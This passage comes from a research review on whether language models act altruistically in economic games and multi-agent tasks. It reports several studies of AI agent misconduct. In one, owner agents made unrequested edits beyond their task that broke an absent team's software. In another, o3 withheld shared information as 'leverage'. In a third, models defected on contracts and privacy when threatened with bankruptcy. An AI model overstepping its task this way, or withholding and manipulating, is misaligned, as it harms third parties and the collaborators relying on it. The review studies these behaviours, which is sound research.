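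In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters, also in 24 models. They ranked each model's values once by its statements and once by its choices, then correlated the two rankings. When the models could answer the stated-preference questions neutrally or abstain, the correlation with their forced choices rose substantially, because weak preferences dropped out. But when the models could also abstain from the choices, they did so often enough that the correlation fell to around zero or below.

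The same models can thus look consistent or inconsistent depending on when they are allowed to decline to answer. Mahajan and colleagues also put a model's stated preferences into the system prompt while it made its choices. This did not reliably make the choices match the preferences on AIRiskDilemmas, the set of dilemmas they used for this test.

Revealed preferences also change with the story used to present the choice, as in the currency trade that Cook and colleagues used. A model that rates itself as generous and then keeps the money in such a trade may not have contradicted itself.

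### Consequences written into the prompt

At the third level, researchers add consequences to the prompt. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) is mainly about how demographic labels affect moral decisions, but it also reports a test in which 14 models resolved 100 everyday dilemmas with and without a description of the consequences. In one, a teacher finds that a friend and colleague is bullying students. If she keeps quiet, the bullying gets worse and she loses her job for negligence. If she reports him, the friendship ends.

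Most models made the same decision in both versions 73 to 97 percent of the time. Qwen3-VL 8B changed 27 decisions out of 100, the most of any model, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 16. GPT-OSS 20B changed the least of these models, but it gave usable answers to both versions of only 58 dilemmas. Gemma 2 9B never changed its decision, but only nine of its dilemmas allowed a comparison.

These figures measure how often descriptions of consequences change models' decisions, but not whether models treat the consequences as real. The added text gives the teacher new information, including a selfish reason to report her friend, so a thoughtful person might also change her mind. Many of the dilemmas don't set self-interest against the common good, and Shafiei and colleagues did not report whether the changed decisions were more or less altruistic.

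Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, came closer to isolating the effect of a consequence by changing only what depended on the choice. Nine models chose between a guaranteed number of tokens and an even chance of a larger or smaller number. The tokens were worthless at first. In later versions, the prompt linked the final total to a benefit for the model itself, another AI or a person. An AI would get more processors to run on or have its later answers steered towards helpfulness, and a person would get $10 per token.

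There were 42 usable comparisons between a choice with a consequence and the same choice without one. In 18 of them, the consequence made the model reliably more cautious, so it accepted a smaller certain amount in place of the gamble. In two, the model became slightly less cautious, and the other 22 showed no reliable change. Most of the shifts were small. For a gamble worth ten tokens on average, Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 0.67 tokens less when the tokens were worth money to a person, and Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 0.25 less.

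Consequences for the models themselves are most relevant to altruism because they suggest what a model might treat as its own payoff. Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick changed their choices when at least one of the two benefits would go to them. Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not, and the ninth model's answers were too erratic to use.

Mikaelson and colleagues did not try to convince the models that the payoffs would arrive, and they take no position on whether models treat any such choice as real. People also become more cautious when real money is at stake, and a model could have learned this pattern from text about people without treating the processors as something it might gain or lose.

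The study also included 13 more realistic vignettes, including one about a pension fund choosing between a steady investment and a risky one. Most models still chose whichever option had the higher average payoff, but Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six of the vignettes. In one, an AI can either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or accept an even chance of 80 or 10. Opus 5 took the certain 14, although the gamble averages 45, and wrote that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. Gemini 3.8 Flash treated independence as a quantity to maximise.

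Mikaelson and colleagues warn that such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its choice. But this one raises a problem for any attempt to reward a model. A model makes a sacrifice only if it wants what it gives up. If Opus 5 handed its extra independence to another AI, researchers could record a real transfer without knowing whether Opus 5 had wanted to keep it. The gambles didn't test generosity, because nobody else lost or gained when the model kept its tokens.

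### Payment in usage tokens

Johnson and Obradovich (2022), in *Measuring an artificial intelligence agent's trust in humans using machine incentives*, went further and committed to paying the model in tokens, the units of text by which OpenAI charges for its models. They bought tokens at two cents per thousand to spend on using the model they were testing, text-davinci-003, a relative of the original ChatGPT that is now many generations old.

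They used a *trust game*, in which one player can pass money to another, who receives a multiple of it and decides how much to return. Johnson was the second player and used his own money. If the model answered "B", he would buy a fixed number of tokens. If it answered "A", he would buy any number he liked, from none to three times as many. Trusting him by answering "A" therefore benefited the model only if he bought more than a third of the maximum.

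In half of the games, the researchers told the model that the payoffs were hypothetical. They also ran a version without trust, in which an unspecified random process set the number of tokens after an answer of "A". The table shows how often the model answered "A", out of 110 games in each condition:

| Game | Payoffs real | Payoffs hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first experiment | 103 | 26 |
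| Trust game, second experiment | 77 | 45 |
| Random amount, first experiment | 0 | 10 |
| Random amount, second experiment | 0 | 3 |

The model trusted Johnson more often when the payoffs were real. If its cooperative answers were only talk, one would expect the opposite. It almost never chose "A" in the random version, so a preference for uncertainty or for the letter A doesn't explain its choices.

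However, the result may reflect wording more than payment. The difference between real and hypothetical payoffs shrank from 70 percentage points to 29 after Johnson and Obradovich made the wording more uniform and automated the questions for the second experiment. The prompts still had to differ, since one had to tell the model that nothing was at stake. The size of the payoff had no detectable effect, although the fixed amount ranged from $5.30 to $16.20 worth of tokens. A player who wants tokens might think harder about trusting a stranger with three times as many.

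OpenAI limited how fast customers could buy tokens, so Johnson and Obradovich were still buying them when they wrote the paper, long after the model had answered. It is also unclear how the purchases would benefit the model. The money goes to OpenAI, and the tokens let Johnson give the model more text to process, which could equally count as more work.

A self-interested player will also trust someone who is likely to pay her back, so trust is not quite altruism. The dictator game avoids this problem. In *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism* (2023), Johnson and Obradovich paid OpenAI models in tokens to play it, with another AI, the experimenter or an anonymous charity as the recipient. Before the game, they had each model choose its own payoff from a range, with nobody else affected.

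That preliminary task is a useful check for any study of altruism in models. If a model doesn't take the largest payoff when only its own payoff is at stake, a smaller payoff in the dictator game isn't evidence that it gave something up for the recipient. The most capable model usually took the largest payoff in the preliminary task, and it also shared the most as a dictator. It gave more to other AIs than to the experimenter or the charity. That pattern fits a model that pursues payoffs and gives some away, but a model that had learned how people play such games might behave the same way.

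In 2025, Johnson and Obradovich published a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* on altruism in language models. According to an article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, they found that models simulate human altruism in specific social experiments. "Simulate" is a suitable word because it describes a resemblance to human behaviour without implying that the model cares about the recipient or the tokens.

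### Promised outcomes and the quality of work

If a model can't spend money, a researcher can still check whether it works harder for an outcome it appears to prefer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) did this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, saving members of different animal species, or adopting different policies. From these choices they calculated each model's ranking of the outcomes. The rankings were coherent enough to predict, on average, 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the calculation.

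Next, the models wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese. They were told that each task was a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome near the top of its ranking and once for an outcome near the bottom. Three other language models then judged which piece was better, without seeing the promised outcomes.

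The piece written for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2 percent of the comparisons that produced a winner (95 percent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), compared with the 50 percent expected if the outcome made no difference. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the high-ranked outcome, so the null result does not come from a few unresponsive models.

A null result could also mean that the models can't write better on demand, or that the judges can't tell the difference. Zhou and Ackerman checked this with prompts that kept the promised outcome fixed and either did or didn't urge the model to do its best. The pieces written after a direct request for effort won 76.8 percent of the time. When a model was told it was "world-class" at the task, its pieces won 61.2 percent of the time against those written when it was told it was "skilled".

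The judges may have partly rewarded length. Asking for effort added about 17 words to an essay and 66 to a failure report, and the judges tended to favour longer pieces. But they also preferred the translations made with that request 61.8 percent of the time, and translations leave less room to add material. The models can evidently change how they write when asked, but promising them an outcome they rank highly doesn't have the same effect.

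The sponsor did affect the models' work when the money would go to something generally harmful. That work won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with work for which no sponsor was mentioned. Zhou and Ackerman excluded refusals, so the difference came from worse writing. They had chosen causes that developers probably train models to avoid, so the effect may come from that training rather than from concern about what the sponsor would do.

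Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes motivate a model in other settings. The choices may still reflect real preferences. A conscientious translator who would rather help one charity than another may work equally hard for both, so comparing her translations would not reveal her preference. The models' worse work for harmful causes is some evidence that the cause can affect how well they write, but they could still have preferences among ordinary causes that don't affect their writing.

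Stated preferences may also predict some kinds of behaviour and not others. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' donation advice and refusals matched their measured preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. They also cite Xu and colleagues (2025), who found that models often endorse a position and then act inconsistently with it. A generous answer in a vignette might therefore predict a model's advice fairly well but be a poor guide to how hard it would work for someone else.

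None of this tested altruism in a social dilemma. Both the high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes mostly helped others, and the model gave up nothing of its own for either. To test whether a model will give up something to help others, researchers could give it its own task to finish and have it choose whether to spend time or steps it needs for that task on helping another agent.

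## Cooperation when agents have their own tasks to finish

A language model that works as an agent usually has a limited number of *turns*, the replies in which it can read files, write code or send messages. Each turn it spends on another agent's problem leaves one fewer for its own task. Helping can therefore make the agent fail its own task, without the prompt having to describe a penalty for helping.

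Having an agent spend turns on helping others tests generosity better than having it give away imaginary money. The agent can't get the turns back, and researchers can test its work to measure how much the help set it back. Developers also train models to complete tasks, so there is more reason to think they pursue task success than money. Even so, a model may have no stake in its score, and a failed task mainly hurts whoever assigned it. Giving up turns is also a sacrifice only when they are scarce. An agent that needs six of its 15 turns can give away the other nine without hurting its own work, so giving them away is not altruistic as defined earlier.

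### Favours in a shared code repository

In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) had two copies of a model play software engineers who share a code repository. Each engineer owns certain files, and the software blocks changes to the other's. One agent, the requester, gets tasks that need a change in a file belonging to the other agent, the owner. The owner's tasks need only its own files. The agents keep these roles for all 12 tasks in a run, so the owner never needs a favour in return. Each agent earns 10 points for every hidden test its own work passes and is prompted to maximise its total.

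Agents are supposed to send changes to files they don't own through an administrator, a simple program that reviews the changes. The administrator is available for the first two tasks but not for the other ten. A file's owner can still edit it, and Choudhury and colleagues count a *favour* when the owner does this for the requester without review. The edit must go beyond the owner's own task and supply something the requester's task needs. Promises and approval don't count.

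Half of the ten tasks are traps, in which the most obvious edit breaks software belonging to a team that has no agent in the conversation. A safe alternative always exists. Choudhury and colleagues also measured favours in real open-source repositories, without traps. The table gives the share of tasks with a favour in each setting, and the share of favours on trap tasks that caused harm:

| Model | Favours, synthetic repositories | Harmful favours on trap tasks | Favours, real repositories |
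|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 70.2% | 49.7% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60.4% | 70.3% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 43.2% | 75.2% | 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29.0% | 0.0% | 89.0% |

In the synthetic repositories, owners passed about 98 percent of the tests on their own tasks. Doing favours therefore took almost nothing away from their own work, so few of the favours can have been altruistic choices.

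The two models that helped most in the synthetic repositories helped least in the real ones. In the real repositories, an owner could approve the requester's finished change with a single action, which might explain why Claude and Gemini helped more there, but not why the other two helped less.

### What happened when turns ran short

To make helping compete with the owner's own work, Choudhury and colleagues reduced the owner's turns. They did this only with GPT-6 Luna, in 20 runs per condition:

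| Owner's turns per task | Told to help | Tasks with a favour |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | no | 86% |
| 8 | no | 43% |
| 4 | no | 0% |
| 4 | yes | 87% |

With four turns and no instruction to help, owners still succeeded at their own tasks 98 percent of the time. Their behavior was consistent with helping only when they had turns to spare.

The last row shows that four turns were enough for both jobs, so a lack of turns doesn't explain why the favours stopped. The model helped within that limit only when told to, which suggests that the limit made it less inclined to help.

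However, besides supplying a motive, the instruction told owners to finish their own task first and then always attempt the change the other engineer wanted, including changes requested only from the administrator. It also said they could do both in the same response. An owner without the instruction might have been willing to help but not realised it could do both. Because the instruction put the owner's own task first, even the 87 percent figure is not evidence that the model would sacrifice its own points.

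The fall from 86 to 43 percent has a similar complication. Before every turn, owners with a reduced budget saw a reminder of how many turns remained. The 15-turn figure comes from the ordinary set-up, apparently without that reminder, so the mention of scarcity may have caused some of the fall. Running the 15-turn condition with the same countdown would settle this.

The 86 percent rate depends on which line of a failed test's output agents see after each task. When Choudhury and colleagues showed the last line, GPT-6 Luna's owners did favours on 65 percent of tasks. When they showed the line naming the error instead, the rate was 86 percent on the same tasks, although owners gave up no less and gained no more by doing a favour.

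### Harm from help that nobody asked the owner for

Everyone in the conversation can read requests to the administrator, and owners often acted on them without being asked. This unrequested help made up 52 percent of favours across the four models in the synthetic repositories.

In one trap task, the requester needs pages of up to 1,000 items, but a shared setting limits them to 100. The owner raised the limit for everyone, which broke an absent team's software, when it could have added a separate setting for the requester. Choudhury and colleagues use software tests rather than opinion to identify harm, counting a favour as harmful if the absent team's tests fail and then pass again once the favour is undone.

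GPT-6 Luna's agents were also told to ask only the administrator for changes. Requesters always obeyed, but owners still did favours on 61 percent of tasks without being asked. On trap tasks, 44.4 percent of these favours caused harm, almost the same as the 44.7 percent without the rule. The owners were helping the colleague whose request they could see, at the expense of a team that was not part of the conversation.

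A rule aimed at the owners worked much better. When one sentence in the prompt told GPT-6 Luna agents not to make changes that their own task didn't need, favours fell to zero and owners passed all their own tests. Favours also disappeared when the administrator stayed available throughout, which gave requesters another way to get the change.

### Help that costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed the cost of helping altogether and told the agents to cooperate. Ten copies of a model work together for 20 rounds. Each always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces of information, which other agents usually hold. A public directory lists who holds what. Agents can request information, send copies of the information they hold and submit finished tasks as often as they like. A finished task earns the agent that submits it $10,000 of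 imaginary revenue. Sending information neither earns nor costs the sender anything, but the agents' stated goal is to maximise the whole group's revenue.

Sharing does not reduce the sender's own payoff, so it is worthwhile for any agent that gives positive weight to others' payoffs. A simple program completed 204 tasks by always asking, sending and submitting.

An agent might fail to match the program because it is unwilling to share or because it doesn't ask for what it needs. To separate these, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. With automatic requests, the software asked for every missing piece, and the model decided whether to send it. With automatic replies, the software sent everything the model asked for, so unwillingness to share could no longer reduce output. The results, as percentages of the program's 204 tasks, were:

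| Model | Nothing automated | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

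OpenAI's o3 could clearly request information and submit tasks, since it reached 95 percent with automatic replies. Yadav and colleagues conclude that its main problem was withholding information. Its private notes support this, since about 39 percent contained phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The search counted any use of the word "leverage", so 39 percent may be somewhat too high.

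The evidence of withholding is much weaker for o3-mini. It answered 95 percent of requests when nothing was automated, and only 0.1 percent of its notes contained such language. Automating the requests cut its output by two thirds, which would be odd if its only problem were unwillingness to share. The number of automatic requests may have overwhelmed it. Agents still had to submit their own tasks in that condition, and o3-mini submitted only 61 percent of those it could have. o3 submitted only 43 percent, so part of its shortfall also came from something other than withholding.

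A bonus of $1,000 for each piece shared raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100. Telling agents the best policy, which was to ask for what they needed, send what others requested and submit at once, raised output to 63 tasks without a bonus. The bonus gave agents a selfish reason to share, but it also drew their attention to sharing, so the larger gain doesn't establish that o3 was pursuing its own revenue.

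Across the eight models, output was not reliably related to general capability. o3's behaviour clearly shows that assistants do not always help when they can, though it may not be typical of newer models, since these eight date from 2025.

### Moral roles and the threat of bankruptcy

Backmann and colleagues tested how language models act when cooperation is also the ethical choice. Their framework, MoralSim, sets a prisoner's dilemma or a public goods game in one of three stories. Business partners have signed a contract to report earnings truthfully, rival AI companies can respect or violate users' privacy, or rival manufacturers can make a cleaning product safe or harmful to the environment. The opponent either always cooperates or always defects. In half the set-ups, a company that earns less than 20 in any month goes bankrupt and the simulation ends. The prompts give the agents no explicit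 goal.

Nine models played these games and neutral versions without a moral story. The table shows how often they cooperated, counting partial contributions in the public goods game:

| Model | Neutral | Moral story |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% |
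| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

Every model cooperated more when the game had a moral story, but how much more varied greatly.

All nine models cooperated more in the moral versions of the public goods game than in the prisoner's dilemma, and the payoffs alone can't explain this. In the cleaning-product version of the prisoner's dilemma, with 88 customers, two honest companies get 44 each. A lone cheat gets 66 and leaves 22 for its rival, and if both cheat, a scandal leaves them with 30 each. Both companies therefore do better when both are honest than when both cheat. In the moral versions of the public goods game, however, nothing multiplies the pool. For each unit contributed, the giver loses half a unit and the other player gains half a unit, so the pair gains nothing. By the formula used earlier, contributing would require caring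 about the other player as much as about oneself. The models may have been keeping the contract or protecting privacy and the environment, but concern for the other player's earnings is an unlikely explanation.

GPT-4o also responded in opposite ways to the same payoffs when the story changed. In the privacy version of the prisoner's dilemma, without the threat of bankruptcy, it cooperated 40 percent of the time with a cooperative rival and 75 percent with one that always defected. In the contract version, the figures were 100 and 7 percent. Each figure is an average of only five runs, but the reversal is large.

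Bankruptcy is only a described cost, although it does end the run. A company that stays honest while its rival cheats gets a quarter of the customers, so it goes bankrupt if the market has fewer than 80. If it cheats too, it gets 30 customers and survives. Eight of the nine models cooperated less on average when bankruptcy was possible, while DeepSeek-V3's rate barely changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation rate fell from 100 percent to 2 percent in the privacy version with a cooperative rival, even though honesty would have bankrupted it only if the market fell below 40 users.

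### A generous disposition or a response to cues

If a model gave other players' payoffs a fixed weight, it should help more when helping requires less sacrifice, and more generous models should stay more generous across tasks. GPT-6 Luna did fewer favours as turns became scarce, which fits the first prediction. But the models' rankings nearly reversed between the two kinds of repository, and DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini also switched places between studies. When requests were automatic and helping required no sacrifice, DeepSeek-R1's groups completed about four times as many tasks as o3-mini's. In the moral games, where cooperating did require a sacrifice, o3-mini cooperated three times as often as DeepSeek-R1. Part of the difference may be because o3-mini was flooded with requests.

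Some tendencies carry over from economic games to teamwork. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, had 41 open models play six economic games and then work in teams that analysed data and wrote reports. The agents in each team shared a budget that shrank with every token they used. Models that took more from a shared pool in one of the games produced less accurate, less complete and lower-quality reports, even after adjustment for general ability. But models that gave more to their group in a public goods game also produced less accurate and less complete reports, though of higher quality. Team performance therefore did not consistently rise or fall with generosity in the games.

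Instructions and cues seem to explain the models' choices better than a stable generous disposition does. Models have different defaults, but a rule about whose task comes first, a countdown of turns or a signed contract can change their choices drastically. None of these experiments had a human baseline. A human engineer may well add one line to a file she owns when a colleague is stuck without it, so even a favour rate of 86 percent isn't evidence of excess altruism.

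## Helpfulness training and idealised norms as causes

Cheung et al. and Araujo and Uhlig both suggested that models are generous because developers train them to be helpful, but neither team tested this on base models. A rival explanation is that the text models learn from already makes people sound kinder than they are.

### What each cause would do

Suppose raters compare two answers to a question about dividing $100 with a stranger, one that proposes keeping everything and one that proposes giving $50. Most raters would probably prefer the second, and training on their ratings would make giving more likely. Training could have this effect even if raters never saw a dictator game like this one, because a habit learned from considerate answers to other questions could carry over.

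If idealised norms in the training text cause the excess altruism, it would already be present before the model is trained on human ratings. Advice columns, children's stories and codes of conduct describe behaviour that people approve of, and few people write about quietly keeping money for themselves. A base model that continued such text faithfully would therefore overstate how much people give.

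The two causes can also add up. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, cite a formula for a common kind of training, in which developers reward approved answers but penalise departures from the base model. If p₀(x) is the base model's probability of answer x, r(x) is the reward for it and β is the strength of the penalty, the best trained model has probabilities

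p(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β).

For a choice between giving and keeping, this means that

log odds of giving after training = log odds before + (r(give) − r(keep))/β.

Norms in the text affect the first term on the right, and raters affect the second. If the base model gives in 30 percent of its answers and the difference in reward is twice β, the trained model gives in 76 percent. If the base model gives in 50 percent, the same difference in reward raises this to 88 percent. We can't tell from the final figure alone how much each cause contributed.

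Taken separately, the explanations make different predictions:

| | If training is the cause | If norms in text are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | gives about as much as people | already gives more than people |
| Fine-tuned version | gives more than the base model | gives about as much as the base model |
| Others can see the choice | only the fine-tuned version gives more | both versions give more, as people do |
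| The prompt asks for selfishness | the fine-tuned version still gives | both versions give little, since text is full of selfish characters |

The last prediction is the least certain, because fine-tuning also teaches models to follow instructions. A fine-tuned model might therefore play a selfish character better than its base version does.

### Cooperation before and after fine-tuning

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of each of seven small open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters: the base model, a version with further training on example answers, and a version with additional training on preferences or other rewards. Copies of each version played seven games for 200 rounds. In the public goods game, each player in a group of three or five contributed everything or nothing in every round, with a marginal per-capita return between 0.4 and 0.8.

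The table shows how often they contributed, averaged over those returns, when they could see up to 40 earlier rounds:

| Model family | Base | After example answers | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 10% | 7% | 13% |
| SmolLM2 | 100% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeekMath | 99% | 36% | 4% |
| InternLM2 | 37% | 39% | 46% |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 16% | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 / Tülu 3 | 98% | 38% | 30% |
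| Mistral / Zephyr | 48% | 54% | 89% |
| Average | 58% | 38% | 37% |

On average, fine-tuning lowered contributions, the opposite of what the training explanation predicts. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell even further, from 54 percent for base models to 14 and then 10 percent. The effect differed between model families, however. Zephyr became much more cooperative, while DeepSeekMath, whose later training centred on mathematics, almost stopped contributing.

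The base models' high contribution rates are weak evidence of altruism. When the return falls from 0.8 to 0.4, a player must put six times as much weight on others' payoffs for a contribution to be worthwhile in a single round. Yet this change lowered the base models' average contribution rate by less than three percentage points, compared with about ten for the fine-tuned versions.

SmolLM2's base model chose the cooperative option at least 99 percent of the time in five games. But it made almost the lowest possible claim in the *traveller's dilemma*, where two players name amounts and both do well if both name high ones. A bias toward the first option could produce this pattern if the cooperative option and the lowest claim were both listed first.

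A model's choices in long games also reflect both its own inclination and its reaction to its partners. When Liu and colleagues let the models see 40 earlier rounds instead of two, cooperation across six games fell by only about 1 point for base models, but by about 8 points after training on examples and about 11 after the later training. A fine-tuned model may start out generous and cooperate less once the others do.

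In a one-shot public goods game, the final versions of the models contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than the versions trained only on examples. The spread across the seven model families implies a 95 percent interval of roughly 2 to 15 points. This modestly supports helpfulness training as a cause, but the training after the examples had no clear effect on cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

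For Nemotron-Cascade, Liu and colleagues followed the model through more stages. These are its one-shot cooperation rates, averaged over five games:

| Stage | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| Base | 55% |
| Example answers | 40% |
| Human preferences | 56% |
| Obeying explicit constraints on the response | 67% |
| Mathematics | 66% |
| Programming | 61% |
| Software repair | 62% |

Training on examples lowered the model's cooperation, and training on human preferences then raised it by 16 points, but only back to the base model's level. The examples covered reasoning and coding as well as dialogue, so the fall may have little to do with helpfulness. The next stage rewarded the model for following instructions about its answer, with no obvious reward for kindness. This raised cooperation by another 11 points. A rise in cooperation after fine-tuning therefore does not necessarily mean that raters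 taught the model to be considerate.

Liu and colleagues had no human comparison group and did not use the dictator game. No published study appears to give the dictator game to base and fine-tuned versions of one model and compare both with people. Such a study would be harder to run because a base model may not answer the question. In their experiments on human decisions, Shapira and colleagues found that base models had to be given a partly written answer to complete. When the prompt had a less structured ending, the probability of a valid answer fell from around 90 percent to below 10 percent.

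### What people approve of and what they do

Shapira and colleagues tested how well language models predict people's decisions, using 120 pairs of base and fine-tuned models and 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated two-player games. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 usable comparisons, but in one-shot games the fine-tuned model predicted better in 57 of 71. They conclude that fine-tuning makes models predict the behaviour people endorse rather than how people actually behave.

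That fits the training explanation, but "normative" can mean either the fairness and cooperation that raters may endorse or the game-theoretic standard of *Nash equilibrium*, an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only her own choice. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, both players defect in equilibrium. Across the one-shot games, the fine-tuned models' predictions correlated more strongly with equilibrium (0.41 on average) than the base models' did (0.28). These results don't suggest that fine-tuning makes models expect more kindness.

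*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions on a much larger collection of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. Fine-tuned models predicted people's responses less well than base models, and the gap widened between generations. For Alibaba's Qwen models, it grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Fine-tuning on human choices had the opposite effect. Centaur, the model that Cheung and colleagues compared with Llama, predicted people's responses better than its base model, even on new tasks.

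The base models' advantage in predicting people's choices seems to come from using a player's history, so it leaves open how generous they expect a stranger to be and whether text greatly idealises people. Binz and colleagues used transcripts of whole experimental sessions, and a model that has just read nine selfish choices by one person can predict a tenth without knowing how generous people usually are. In Shapira and colleagues' bargaining games, fine-tuned models predicted better in the first round, before the players had any history, by 61 comparisons to 32, but base models predicted better from the second round onwards.

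*Whose Norms?* (2026) set cultural norms against personal preferences and found that fine-tuning made DeepSeek and Mistral models follow norms more, while Llama and Qwen models allowed more room for personal preference. If its effect on sharing money also differs between models, "fine-tuning" is too broad a category to explain excess altruism.

Training a model on text about what people actually did doesn't guarantee that it will imitate them either. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) repeated dictator games from a well-known 2002 experiment, in which the dictator chose between two fixed ways of dividing money. Models with no assigned character chose quite differently from the original participants, even though the published results were almost certainly in their training data. Llama 3 70B seemed more selfish, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model leaned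 towards the division with the larger total.

### Better answers under assessment

People often describe themselves more favourably when they expect others to judge them, a tendency called *social desirability bias*. Salecha and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, tested models for it with personality questionnaires. They varied how many questions a model saw, because a longer list makes it more obvious that the questions are a personality test. With more questions, the models' answers shifted towards desirable traits.

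GPT-4's questionnaire answers shifted in a flattering direction by 1.20 human standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 88th percentile. Llama 3's shifted by 0.98. The bias seemed larger in the newer models tested, though even these are now several generations old. All the models were assistants, so the result fits the explanation that assistant training causes the bias. But people also flatter themselves on questionnaires, and a base model could learn to do the same from text.

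Question format strongly affects how far models tilt towards socially desirable answers. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had nine models answer as invented people with known personality profiles. The tilt was strong on rating scales. It shrank substantially when the models chose between two statements of similar desirability, and their answers still largely matched the assigned profiles. The tilt is much harder to remove this way in a dictator game, because giving something usually looks better than giving nothing.

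*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a test that presents the same question in an anonymous setting and a public one. A model scores 1 if it reports undesirable behaviour only when anonymous, and −1 if it does so only in public. Researchers could adapt this design for altruism by giving base and fine-tuned models a dictator game in both settings, which would directly test the table's prediction about observed choices.

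*PACIFIC* (2026) attributes another desirability effect to training on human feedback. A model had to infer users' personality traits from their stated preferences. It identified every user with a high score on a trait, but at most 40 percent of those with a low score. Training on human feedback may have made it avoid unflattering judgements, but a base model trained mostly on flattering descriptions of people could make the same mistakes.

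### Raising or lowering cooperation on purpose

Researchers can reward generosity directly to test whether training can change it. According to *MoralReason* (2025), Tennant and colleagues did this in 2024 with separate reward functions based on utilitarian ethics, which judges a choice by its consequences, and deontological ethics, which judges it by rules or duties. The trained behaviour carried over to similar games. *MoralReason* objects that the training was long and the test games closely resembled the training games, so the model may not have learned a general moral principle.

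*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses example answers instead of rewards. It fine-tunes GPT-4o into two players for a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. One maximises its own payoff, while the other also considers what would happen if everyone acted as it does. The training examples are the best choices under each set of preferences, calculated with the same beliefs for both players so that any difference between the examples reflects preferences rather than expectations.

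These methods are useful for controlling a model, but they can't show why an ordinary assistant is generous. A developer who rewards cooperation and gets more of it has found one way to produce it, but an ordinary assistant may have become cooperative in another way.

### Models with instructions to be greedy

Experiments with assigned characters, or *personas*, test whether a prompt can override a model's default generosity. Results from early models are hard to interpret because these models often failed to play the character at all. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2024) gave GPT-3.5 altruistic, cooperative, competitive and selfish personas in the dictator game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model could make choices that suited these personas to some extent, particularly in the dictator game, but only its later version showed evidence of altruistic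 behaviour. The paper also describes an earlier study in which personas had no effect on older versions of GPT-3.

These failures did not always make the models more generous. In *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (2023), GPT-3.5 made many errors when its prompt asked it to care about the other player's payoff, and GPT-3 followed the instruction in only one choice. If a model fails to be altruistic on request, it may also be misunderstanding the instruction when it fails to be greedy on request.

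Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, tested six later models in 2,700 ultimatum games. The players divided $10 and had up to five rounds to agree. Each received a greedy, fair or selfless persona and chose a strategy from a list. They almost always chose one that suited the persona, but greedy and selfless players still acted less extremely than the researchers expected. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences may discourage extreme play.

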